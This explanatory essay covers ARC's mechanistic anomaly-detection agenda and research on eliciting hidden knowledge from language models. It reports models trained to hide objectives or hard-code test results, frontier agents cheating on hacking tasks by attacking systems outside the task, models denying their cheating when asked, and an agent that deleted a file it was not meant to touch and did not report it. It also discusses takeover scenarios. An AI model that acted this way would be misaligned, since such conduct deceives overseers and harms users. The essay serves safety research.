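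Knowing a model's structure can help a great deal. Suppose the detector fires only if three conditions hold at once, each with probability one in a million, and the structure of the model and detector shows that they are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Developers can estimate each condition separately with about a million samples, or three million in total. Sampling the catastrophe directly would take about 10¹⁸.

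This shortcut works only if the three conditions really are independent. If one hidden cause always produced all three together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. Winer describes the aim as breaking a frightening object into pieces that can't conspire against the people analysing it. Looking at one neuron at a time wouldn't achieve this, because deception could arise from how harmless-looking neurons interact.

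### The matching sampling principle

Until 2025, ARC had no standard for deciding whether an estimate was good enough. It then chose random sampling as the baseline. ARC conjectures that, given the right explanation, an estimator that reasons from a network's structure can always do at least as well as sampling. It calls this the *matching sampling principle*.

Let *M*_θ(*x*) be the output of a network with weights θ, including any built-in catastrophe detector, on a random input *x*. Averaging the outputs for 1/ε² random inputs estimates the mean output with an expected squared error of ε² times the output's variance. For ε = 0.01, this requires 10,000 inputs. If the output is yes about half the time, the variance is 0.25 and the typical error is half a percentage point.

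ARC first conjectured that for every architecture *M* there is an estimator *G*, and for every θ an explanation π not much longer than θ, such that *G* takes no more time than sampling and has no larger an error. This has an obvious loophole, because π could simply contain the answer. ARC closed it by adding a second input *c*, a randomly chosen context that nobody knows when π is written. The condition on the error is now

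E_*c*[(*G*(θ, π, *c*, ε) − E_*x*[*M*_θ(*c*, *x*)])²] ≤ ε² E_*c*[Var_*x*(*M*_θ(*c*, *x*))]

The left side is the estimator's average squared error over contexts, and the right side is the error that sampling would achieve. An explanation that is good for many unpredictable questions has to contain some information about how the network works.

The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a term ARC hasn't formally defined. Winer's working rule is never to assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. Suppose a network takes 20-bit inputs, of which there are 1,048,576, and a crude argument suggests that its average output is 0. An estimator checks 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would put the average close to 1. A mechanistic estimator adds up only the outputs it has checked and returns 100/1,048,576, or about 0.0001, until it is given an explanation of why the output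 keeps being 1.

That makes more sense for a model that may be behaving well only because it recognizes a test than for an ordinary calculation, where it seems unreasonable. A hundred good answers from such a model are weak evidence that the next will be good.

ARC aims only to match sampling on networks in general, because some features of a network are due to chance. If the output depends on 1,024 effectively random cases and there is time to check only 512, no explanation can do much better than checking those 512. ARC expects a method that matches sampling on such networks to far outperform it on trained ones, which contain a lot of structure.

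The principle is still worst-case, like ARC's earlier work, because it must hold for every θ, including weights that an opponent has chosen. But the explanation π can be different for each θ. ARC is looking for one *G* that works for every θ when given a suitable π, which is easier than finding a *G* that works for every θ without an explanation.

Developers can use an explanation only if they can find it, so in a second version of the principle, which ARC calls "train and explain", an explaining algorithm runs alongside training and takes about as long. This could double the cost of training. ARC calls that a small price for avoiding catastrophe, though a lab in a close race might disagree. Doubling the cost also stretches the requirement that a safe method cost little more than an unsafe one.

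### Networks with random weights

ARC has made most of its progress on an average-case form of the principle, where the estimator only has to match sampling on average over random instances. A network with random weights hasn't learned anything, so the estimator doesn't need to be given an explanation of the network. Hilton (2026), in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, compares this case to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would be to follow a network as training changes it, which he expects to be much harder.

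The method starts with calculations that are easy to do for a single neuron. Many neurons output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If the input follows a standard bell curve, the average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399, while an average over 100 random samples would typically be off by about 0.06. A neuron in the next layer adds up many such outputs, so its input also roughly follows a bell curve, and the method can repeat the calculation.

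This approximation introduces errors. The algorithm corrects for them by tracking *cumulants*, a series of statistics that begins with averages and covariances and continues with measures of how far a distribution departs from a bell curve. Tracking more cumulants makes the estimate more accurate but takes more computation.

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, their method needs less computation than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof covers networks with polynomial activation functions. In experiments with more common activation functions and a width of 256, the best versions of the method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers,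 the versions that tracked the most cumulants did worse than sampling.

The method also worked well for rare events. With about as much computation as 5,695 samples require, its error stayed below 30% for events with a probability of around 1 in 570,000. That many samples would have about a 1% chance of including such an event.

Wu and colleagues then trained a small network to imitate a random network twice as wide, using only the estimates. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the guarantees apply only to random networks and the small network stops being random as it learns.

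ARC has similar methods for some other random problems, including estimating what share of true-or-false assignments satisfies a random 3-SAT formula. Hilton, Robinson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* that none of these problems has learned or worst-case parameters. In June 2026 ARC opened a public contest to improve the network estimators. The first task used networks with eight hidden layers, a depth at which the existing methods had begun to struggle, and ARC offered at least $100,000 in prizes for later rounds (Hilton, Christiano and Wu, 2026, *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*).

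Training can make the method fail even in a simple case. In a network with one hidden layer, where the first set of weights is random and the second is trained, the low-order cumulants may no longer be the largest, so an algorithm that drops the rest can miss most of what matters. By late 2025 ARC had made substantial progress on this case but hadn't solved it.

### A conjecture that an AI system broke

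"Mechanistic" has no definition, so nobody can simply tell an AI system to search for mechanistic estimators. ARC hoped to replace the word with a purely formal property. It conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always does strictly better than sampling, by enough that its *cumulative squared error* is finite.

The squared error of sampling shrinks in proportion to 1/*N* as the number of samples *N* grows. Adding up these errors gives a multiple of

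1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …

which reaches about 14 after a million terms and 21 after a billion, and never stops growing. An estimator with a finite total must therefore improve slightly faster than sampling. If every problem had an estimator like that, AI systems could look for finite totals and perhaps find mechanistic estimators along the way.

After about six months, just as ARC was about to publish, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) reported it on 4 December in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* and verified it with the proof checker Lean. They had found estimators with finite totals for several problems, and those results stand, but the general conjecture is very likely false. The formal property was also an imperfect substitute for being mechanistic, since some refined forms of sampling have the property but aren't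 mechanistic.

Hilton and colleagues call this only a small setback for the matching sampling principle, because an estimator can match sampling without beating it. That seems right, though it also means the principle hasn't passed a test here. They now think it was a mistake to spend about a person-year on a formal problem when it was predictable that AI systems would soon have a good chance of solving it. ARC has since put more effort into conceptual work, writing and infrastructure.

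### Trained networks with a few hundred parameters

In January 2026 ARC published a set of tiny networks that it had been trying to explain. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* contains models with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks. ARC has spent longest on a family that picks out the position of the second-largest number in a list:

| Parameters | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | Explained? |
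|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | All but about 1 in 13,000 | Yes |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | No |

An explanation here means a mechanistic estimate of the model's accuracy. For the smallest model, the researchers showed that its choice between the two numbers depends on *a*₀*x*₀ − *a*₁*x*₁, where the positive coefficients *a*₀ and *a*₁ vary by region. A perfect model would switch its answer exactly where *x*₀ = *x*₁. In the two regions where the model could go wrong, the coefficients match to about 1 part in 2¹¹, which gives an error rate of about 1 in 2π × 2¹¹, or about 1 in 13,000. Measuring this error rate by sampling would take tens of thousands of examples.

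ARC also has a stricter test called surprise accounting, which measures, in bits, the coincidences that an explanation relies on or leaves unexplained. The explanation of the smallest model uses 14 bits to check the signs and sizes of its weights, 4 to compare coefficients, and about 22 for the two close matches, for a total of about 40. If training had to do about 40 bits of selection to find the model, the explanation is complete.

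Checking region by region is infeasible for larger models because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. In the 432-parameter model, the researchers worked out what 5 of the 16 neurons do. Some track the largest number so far, and others track the largest number when one item is left out. This was enough for the researchers to design their own 22-neuron network with 99% accuracy. But most of the other 11 neurons are densely connected, and the partial explanation doesn't give a good estimate of the trained model's accuracy. ARC says matching sampling on this model would be a major breakthrough.

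Later in 2026, Christiano wrote in the comments on *Returning to ARC* that ARC still couldn't succeed even for the simplest networks, and he doubted that any other interpretability method could explain these models either. One commenter replied that their private tool had done so, and gave an accuracy for the 432-parameter model that agreed with sampling to six decimal places. Sampling would need tens of billions of examples to be that precise, so the match may only mean that both figures came from the same examples. Even a genuine match would not meet ARC's challenge, which is to match sampling for the same amount of computation across many altered copies of the model.

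This failure differs from the defeats of the ELK proposals because no breaker had to invent these networks. They came out of ordinary training on a task that any large language model can do, so they are direct evidence that full explanation is hard in practice. How much this matters for safety depends on whether anyone needs explanations this complete. *AlgZoo* attributes ARC's ambition to its worst-case methodology, and adds that partial success at something like low probability estimation could still be useful.

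### Why ARC wants to watch training

Worst-case reasoning has also shaped ARC's plan for larger models. Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, meaning that a program can be scrambled so that no efficient analysis reveals anything beyond its output for each input. Someone could scramble a neural network this way too, and a method that examines only the finished weights would then learn no more than it could by running the network.

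Under worst-case rules, the possibility that training produces a scrambled network defeats every method of that type, though Winer doesn't argue that ordinary training does this. ARC therefore changed its plan, and now hopes to watch training as it happens and record each new piece of structure before it becomes impossible to recover.

This would also address one of the counterexamples to the ELK proposals, in which a model learns things through gradient descent that no AI assistant can teach people with reasonable resources. Whenever the model learned a fact, the explanation would come to include it. If the model's plan relied on chemistry that no human knows, the estimated chance of catastrophe would reflect that chemistry.

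David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, pointed out a practical obstacle in 2025. Labs often build new systems by further training an existing model. If ARC wasn't involved when that model's training began, the lab might have to start from scratch.

ARC doesn't yet know how to turn what it observes into a useful explanation. Its main idea is to convert worst-case instances into average-case ones. Weights that would be very unusual among random networks may be typical of the networks that a particular process produces. AlphaZero, for instance, learned board games by playing against itself, without human data, so in principle a short program containing the rules and the learning algorithm, together with a list of random numbers, fully determines its weights.

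*Competing with sampling* sketches how this might work. If a network has structure that makes the estimator inaccurate, the same structure should allow a shorter description of the network. The explanation is that description, shortened until nothing more can be removed. What remains should look random, so an estimator designed for random instances should work on it.

Mathematicians have proved links between the worst case and random cases for permanents and lattices, but ARC has only an outline of such a link. Winer calls this part of the agenda half-baked and says ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type. He adds that continued failure to find good toy examples "will be a huge red flag."

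### Matolcsi's objections and the 2026 reply

Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he no longer believed in its larger plan. He put the plan's chance of working at about 0%, while his colleagues, he said, usually put it at 10–20%. He explained his reasons in three posts, which Hilton (2025) recommended on ARC's site in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*.

Matolcsi worried most about *empirical regularities*, facts that a model learns from its data and that nothing inside the model explains. For example, a language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text does. An explanation of the model has to include this as a brute fact, since the reasons for it lie in American history. But if explanations can include brute facts, "the model behaves well when asked to" might also count as one, and the explanation would then be useless for detecting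 deception. Matolcsi didn't see how to allow the first kind of brute fact while ruling out the second.

He also thought ARC had no solution to *capacity allocation*, the problem of directing limited effort to the explanations that matter. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that the two are connected. A search that rewards deeper explanations might use up its computing power rediscovering Newton's theory of gravity before it reached anything relevant to deception. Starting from a catastrophe detector might help, but he knew of no plan for tracing its outputs back to the relevant parts of the model.

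Explanations that appeal to goals pose another difficulty. People can explain why a shop has food on its shelves by saying that competent staff want it there, without knowing about each delivery. But if "a competent AI wants the camera to show a diamond" counts as an explanation, it applies equally to an AI that guards the diamond and one that hacks the camera.

Anomaly detection can also raise false alarms. A diamond might stay safe in its vault for a harmless reason that never came up in training, and a detector that flags every new reason would flag this one. An ARC researcher replying to Matolcsi in 2025 counted false alarms among the main objections, along with the danger that the error in estimating a tiny risk would be larger than the risk itself.

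In 2026 a researcher who had returned to ARC, apparently Christiano, posted a long reply beneath the critique. He agreed that one part of the old plan had been alarming. ARC had expected to accept some logical facts without explanation, such as the rule that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. It would then have had no principled reason to require an explanation for a model's honesty.

ARC's new position is that everything in a purely computational system has an explanation. For example, given two chess programs, an estimator should be able to work out how much losing a queen lowers one side's chance of winning, and its answer should be more accurate than one obtained by playing out games with the same amount of computation. ARC would accept facts without explanation only when they concern data from the outside world, and would prefer the simplest ones that suffice. The fact that "Obama"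 follows "Barack" is simple, while the claim that a model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself.

He also thought ARC no longer needed to solve capacity allocation for explanations. A single explanation, about as large as the network, would cover all the structure that training had put into the network, and the estimator would handle unstructured details by spending more time on each question. The problem remains when deciding which facts about the outside world to model. He conceded that ARC's method does not guarantee that an AI built by another AI will be aligned.

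The reply answers the objection about brute facts with a much stronger claim, and the author acknowledged that this makes the agenda look more ambitious. The advantage is that ARC can test the claim without data from the outside world. The *AlgZoo* models are such a test, and so far ARC can't explain most of them. Matolcsi thanked the author for the update but said he was no longer close enough to the work to respond properly.

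Even a full success would leave some of the ELK problem unsolved. Christiano explained in the comments on *Returning to ARC* that the estimator would never report that a model is trying to take over. Developers would instead have to ask something like "What is the chance that an investigation of this incident would find something badly wrong?", and the estimated probability should jump when a takeover attempt begins. If the AI could also fool the investigation, the estimate might stay low. ARC would then have to work out how to refer to the diamond itself, as the cause of what the cameras show, and Christiano says his ideas about this are far from complete.

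### Christiano's odds

Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. He bases the agenda on two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the phenomenon, so if gradient descent can produce a capable network, a similar search can also explain it. He gives the second bet less than even odds, though he finds some encouragement in the history of mathematics, where people have discovered and then reliably explained thousands of surprising patterns by hand.

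He thinks ARC has about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers redundant. His 2021 estimate of 25–50% isn't directly comparable because it covered any worst-case solution and had no deadline. Overall, he thinks ARC's work over the next few years might cut the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%, which he considers an exceptional return for a small organization.

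Because the second bet is specific enough to test, Christiano sees a significant probability that if ARC is going to fail, it will find out within 6 to 12 months. ARC may not have much more time than that. In September 2026 he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that AI systems might fully automate AI research in several months to several years. Two months later he told Patel that there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers didn't slow down.

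ARC is meant as a backup. Christiano gives existing methods a 20–30% chance of breaking down, meaning that developers couldn't get competitive work out of an AI system without it taking over. If that happens, he expects other safety measures to buy months or years, probably not decades, and he wants some of the thinking about alternatives to be finished by then.

In the other 70–80% of cases, existing methods could work in principle. He told a commenter that developers might still lose control in those cases by applying the methods badly, and that pushing the methods much harder would make this significantly less likely. He sees that as one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC.

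## How well can hidden knowledge be elicited from real models?

Researchers can often recover facts and habits that a language model doesn't report, but no method does this reliably. On one benchmark of models with hidden behaviours, an AI investigator found the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts through ordinary conversation and in 58% with the best tool. These experiments all test weaker versions of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), because someone already knows the answer the method is supposed to find.

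### Searching for anything that behaves like truth

One of ARC's proposals was to penalize a reporter for inconsistent answers. A year after the report, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried a very simple consistency check on real language models. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), needs no labelled answers and leaves the model's weights unchanged:

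1. Write out a yes-or-no question twice, once answered "Yes" and once answered "No".
2. Run the model on both versions and record its activations, the numbers that its neurons produce along the way.
3. Look for a weighted sum of the activations that gives each version a sensible probability of being true.

Call the two probabilities *p*⁺ and *p*⁻. Exactly one version is true, so they should add up to 1, and one of them should be close to 0. CCS therefore looks for the weighted sum with the lowest average value of

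(*p*⁺ + *p*⁻ − 1)² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

A pair such as 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.01. The pair 0.5 and 0.5 is just as consistent but useless, and scores 0.25.

According to *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), CCS did better on ten varied datasets than simply asking the model. But features other than truth can also fit the formula. If a character called Alice gives her opinion before each question, a weighted sum that tracks whether a version agrees with Alice gives 1 for one version and 0 for the other, so it gets a perfect score even when Alice is wrong.

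This happens in practice. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) showed that CCS can sort statements by whether a character in the prompt agrees with them, or even by whether they contain irrelevant extra text. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) explains why. Before searching, CCS removes the most conspicuous difference between the two versions of a statement, the word "Yes" or "No". It then tends to find the next most conspicuous difference, which may not be what the model knows. The paper proposes grouping similar examples and adjusting each group separately to cancel out distractions. Canavan and colleagues tried this on a smaller scale and didn't think it changed their overall conclusions.

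The failure has the same structure as ARC's main counterexample, but here a real method applied to a real model found Alice's opinion. It is still much simpler than ARC's failure because Alice's opinion was written in the prompt, whereas a human simulator has to infer what a person would believe.

### Models trained to give wrong answers

A model that gives a wrong answer may not know the right one. To remove that doubt, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, fine-tuned "quirky" models to make errors on questions the models could answer correctly. They then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of the model's activations. According to the summary in *Split Personality Training* (2026), the probes could recover correct answers even when the model's output was wrong.

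In the quirky models, a weighted sum of activations was enough to translate the concept "correct answer". This is encouraging for the builder, since many of ARC's counterexamples depend on translation requiring a lot of computation. But the models had learned about ordinary factual questions from human text, so there was little reason to expect their concepts to be very different from human ones. The researchers also had correct answers for training and testing the probes.

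Several newer methods use reporters that can do more than compute a weighted sum. Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about activations in plain English. *Split Personality Training* trains an alternate persona inside the model, in the hope that it can report on the model's internal state. In April 2026, Anthropic researchers introduced an "introspection adapter" that trains a model to describe behaviours it picked up during fine-tuning. The adapter also worked on models that other researchers might have fine-tuned in very different ways from the training examples. All three methods closely resemble ARC's baseline strategy, because they train on answers that people can check.

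### Labels that no human supplied

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen and colleagues, 2025) introduced internal coherence maximization, a method that uses no human labels. Given a set of unlabelled statements, it searches for true-or-false labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. Canavan and colleagues report that, for small training sets, fine-tuning a model on these labels worked as well as fine-tuning it on the correct ones.

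Matching such a demanding baseline suggests that human labels can be unnecessary for tasks the model already understands. It doesn't show that the method finds truth in general, because labeling statements by what most people would say is also fairly consistent and predictable, and it usually gives the correct answer on ordinary test questions.

Canavan and colleagues therefore built datasets in which truth differs from other properties that a method might detect instead. They gave each method unlabelled examples of a hard task, labelled examples of an easy one, or both. The easy task was to judge statements about which of two numbers is larger. For comparison, they also tested untrained methods, such as asking the model directly or using a random probe, and methods given the correct labels. They ran the tests on Llama 3.1 models with 8 or 70 billion parameters, at three levels of difficulty.

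The first was **a distraction more conspicuous than the truth**. The methods had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to each school maths problem. Most lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy when the prompt indicated that a character agreed with a randomly chosen solution. Most lost less than 5 points when extra punctuation was added, and less than 2 when the tense was changed.

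The researchers also used political statements that fact-checkers had rated for accuracy. Each statement also had a label for its political leaning, which was unrelated to whether it was true. When the prompt asked about political leaning, every method worked as intended. When the prompt asked about factual accuracy, nearly all of them still sorted the statements by political leaning. The exceptions all combined many probes.

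The second difficulty was **lopsided training data**. Developers who want to detect sabotage will have many harmless examples and few or no harmful ones. Canavan and colleagues tested this with sequences of computer commands, measuring the chance that a method ranked a random safe sequence above a random malicious one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. When at least 99% of the training sequences were safe, no method that learned from them scored above 0.75. The probe trained only on number comparisons, with no command sequences, scored 0.87 on the larger model but 0.67 on the smaller one.

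That probe is the experiment's closest equivalent to ARC's baseline, and its results were mixed. A reporter trained on trivial questions about numbers did surprisingly well at recognizing malicious code, but only in one of the two models. Unbalanced training data also didn't always hurt performance. The researchers were surprised that when every training solution to the maths problems was wrong, CCS worked about as well as with balanced data or better. It did significantly worse when every solution was right.

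The third difficulty was **questions with no definite answer**. The researchers mixed maths solutions with political value judgements and checked whether the methods were more confident about the maths. They measured the share of the spread in scores that came from the maths, where 50% would mean equal confidence in both. No method that worked without labels for the mixed dataset reached 60%, though some ranked the maths solutions well. ELK leaves out questions like these, but in practice developers may not know which ones they are, and they can't identify them from the scores if a method answers them confidently.

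Combining many probes, or combining labelled easy examples with unlabelled hard ones, helped in some cases but not reliably. The experiments didn't test methods that fine-tune the whole model, so they don't show that Wen and colleagues' best results would fail in the same way. No model tried to interfere with the methods, either.

### Secret words and hidden objectives

In another group of experiments, researchers give a model something to hide and then try to find it. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (*Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, 2025) trained a model to play a version of Taboo, giving hints about a secret word without saying it. The word appeared in neither the training data nor the prompt, so nobody could find it by reading them.

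They tried questioning the model and looking inside it. One internal method converts activations from the middle of the network into the words they would produce if processing stopped there. Another, the sparse autoencoder, breaks activations into features that people can often label. Both approaches recovered the word in what the researchers called a proof of concept. Their follow-up, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), compared the two approaches on fixed tests, in which no investigator decides what to try next.

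*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), by Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, tested whether researchers could uncover something more complex than a secret word. Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its developers reward it, then trained it to conceal this. Four teams of researchers who didn't know the objective investigated the model with various tools, and three found it. With so few teams, the result is compatible with a true success rate from about 20% to 99%. In a different auditing game, conversation alone wasn't enough for teams to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

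Human teams can't repeat an audit once they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used an AI investigator instead, so researchers could run the same audit many times and compare tools.

### Fifty-six models with something to hide

*AuditBench* contains 14 hidden behaviours. In one, the model slightly favours Russia's geopolitical interests. In another, it gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, and in a third, it fakes solutions to impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B to show each behaviour in two ways, using either conversations that exhibit the behaviour or documents that describe it. They then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

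The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could write up to about 25,000 tokens before making ten guesses. An attempt counted as successful if another model judged that any of the ten matched the real behaviour. The investigator made 16 attempts with each tool on each model, or 896 attempts per tool.

| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a second model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
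| Making the model write the user's messages, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Supplying the start of the model's answer, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Ready-made transcripts from an automated audit | 30.9% |
| Adjusting activations to make the model more "honest" | 22.3% |

Without the second model's help, the three best tools did no better than conversation. In two thirds of the attempts where text completion was available, the investigator never used it.

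The honesty adjustment did worst because the adjusted models often confessed to misbehaviour they hadn't engaged in, so the investigator wasted effort on false leads. Even when a method makes a model sound more honest, the model's answers still need to be checked for accuracy.

Tools that read activations helped in some cases. On one version of a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, conversation succeeded in 1 of 16 attempts, a sparse autoencoder in 8 and an activation oracle in 14. But finding evidence was easier than interpreting it. On the model that faked programming solutions, the autoencoder found features related to competitive programming input and output, but the investigator still asked generic coding questions and missed the behaviour.

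Success depended on how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator found 51.3% of behaviours in the easiest group, which had been trained on documents and then given the weaker training against confession. It found 22.2% in the hardest group, which had been trained on conversations and given the stronger training, and there no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which group is more like future frontier models. The best tool's overall average of 58% therefore depends on the mix of models they chose to test.

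Real hidden behaviours could be harder to find than these. Other work has found that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model's activations. A behaviour that emerged during general training might be more spread out. A developer would also have to decide which of the ten guesses was right, whereas *AuditBench* counts it as a success if any of them is.

### Asking models about their own cheating

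Models also do things that nobody trained them to hide. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported testing five frontier models from OpenAI and Anthropic on hacking tasks. No model was told to cheat, but all five broke the rules in some runs, for example by searching the internet for solutions or attacking systems outside the task. AISI found these cases with an AI monitor that read the models' reasoning and actions. It treats its counts as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some.

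*最新安全评估报告*, a Chinese account by 茄子 (2026), reports that GPT-5.4 attempted to cheat most often, in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), and Claude Mythos Preview least often, in 7.8%. When asked afterwards whether they had cheated, the models called their behaviour wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Asking the models and reading their reasoning each missed some cases.

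This is a much easier problem than ELK. People could read a record of what each model had done, and the question needed no translation from unfamiliar concepts. Even so, simply asking the models often failed. Some failures may have been disagreements about the rules, since a model can accurately report an action but wrongly consider it allowed. AISI also cautioned that cheating doesn't imply a humanlike intention to deceive. The result is therefore good evidence against relying on a model's own account, but weaker evidence that the models knew they had broken the rules and concealed it.

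### Which of ARC's failures have appeared?

Some of the failures in ARC's report have fairly close counterparts in these experiments, while others have none:

| Failure in ARC's report | Closest test on real models | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A reporter tracks belief instead of truth | A character's opinion added to the prompt | Appeared in CCS and reduced most methods' accuracy |
| A reporter copies its labellers' mistakes | Training on flawed human labels or ratings | Appeared |
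| False answers pass a consistency check | CCS on statements with an opinion attached | Appeared |
| Honesty on easy questions doesn't carry over to hard ones | Training on number comparisons, testing on malicious commands | Appeared in the smaller model, much less in the larger one |
| The model uses concepts that people lack | None | Unknown |
| The model knows things that AI assistants can't teach people | None | Unknown |

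Several lines of work give partial evidence for something like a human simulator. Besides the experiments with added opinions, Canavan and colleagues cite work in which training on human labels led models to imitate human mistakes, as ARC had predicted, and work in which human feedback made models more convincing but not more accurate. None of this work has found a component inside a network that calculates what a human observer would believe.

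The experiments also suggest that the wrong answer can win for reasons other than being simpler or faster to compute. In CCS, truth and Alice's opinion are both weighted sums of activations, so neither has an obvious advantage in complexity. Canavan and colleagues think the outcome depends on how prominent each one is in the model. If they're right, better prompts or a few well-chosen labels might fix these particular failures, but a penalty on complexity or computation wouldn't, even if it defeated ARC's human simulator.

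*AuditBench* and the Taboo model don't test deep ontology mismatch. The hidden behaviours in *AuditBench* come from English conversations and documents, and each can be described in one sentence. The Taboo model's secret is an English word. An investigator may fail to find these secrets, but will recognize them on seeing them. In ARC's hardest cases, people could have full access to the model's knowledge and still not know which part of it was about the diamond.

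Success or failure at eliciting implanted secrets therefore can't show whether ontology mismatch occurs. A self-taught chess program like AlphaZero would make a better test, because its concepts needn't match a human player's. Researchers could ask a reporter which side is winning and check some of its answers by playing the games out.

Much practical work depends on what such a test would find. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimates that more than 500 people work on "iterative alignment", which means repeatedly adjusting models based on their outputs. It says this work assumes, among other things, that "a fundamentally humanish ontology is learned". The success of linear probes on factual questions supports that assumption for today's language models, which learn mostly from human writing, but supports it much less for models that learn mostly in other ways.

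### What an average rate can and can't show

A developer might accept that elicitation is imperfect and ask only how often a system misbehaves. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a comparison of 20 models. It includes a benchmark of reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task, and reports the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios.

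*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1% each, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. In one example, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

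These averages are useful because they show that cheating isn't an unavoidable result of building capable agents. The gap between the best and worst models is far too wide to be chance, and Google's newer Gemini 4 models had rates between 8.0% and 19.5%, well below Gemini 3.8 Flash. A worst-case test would not reveal these differences, because every model with a rate above zero fails it.

Smaller differences between models are less reliable. The margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its true rate could be several times higher or lower than that of another model with a similar score. The models' ranking also changes with the hazard. Google's newest models were among the strongest against attacks that hide instructions in material an agent reads.

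Nor does a low average put a tight limit on rare failures. Suppose a model behaves perfectly except in one kind of situation, where it always cheats. If that situation makes up a share *q* of all situations, the chance that 25 randomly chosen scenarios miss it is

(1 − *q*)²⁵

This is 78% when *q* is 1 in 100 and 97.5% when *q* is 1 in 1,000. Gray Swan repeated each variant five times, which improves the estimate for the situations it chose but doesn't add new ones. The calculation also assumes that the scenarios were selected at random, whereas Gray Swan's researchers wrote them.

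Changing agents' surroundings can shift their average behaviour. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do so, and 94% cheated when they saw that the cheating had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Tests of agents working alone would give little warning of this cheating.

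These experiments count actions that testers can recognize. Gray Swan's researchers know what counts as cheating in each of their scenarios. A model that cheated in a way they didn't understand could score very well, which is the weakness ELK is meant to address.

### Every test needs an answer key

Researchers can score an elicitation method only if they know the truth. Canavan and colleagues hide the correct labels from the methods during training, then use them to score the results. Even their fully unsupervised probes depend slightly on those labels. A probe separates statements into two groups without establishing which group is true, so the researchers choose the assignment that scores better. They also choose which layer of the network to read by checking where CCS works best on unmodified maths problems. Someone facing questions that nobody can answer would have to make both choices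 without that help.

Other scoring methods have the same problem. *MechELK* (2026) evaluates a newer elicitation method with four measures, three of which require researchers to know the right answers or which cases contain hidden knowledge. The fourth checks whether the method finds similar directions in the activations for different phrasings of a question. Researchers don't need to know the truth to use this measure, but a reporter that always gave the popular opinion could score just as well on it.

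The need for an answer key also affects how quickly the field can improve. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents develop training methods against ten failures that public benchmarks can measure. One was deception, defined as stating something the model privately knows to be false under pressure. The agents reduced all ten failures, and the improvements carried over to a benchmark the agents had never seen. On the seven failures for which experienced researchers had submitted ideas, the agents beat the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average, though the humans had no chance to refine theirs. Chen and colleagues chose these failures partly because success can be measured, and they name eliciting latent knowledge as an example of a problem where it can't.

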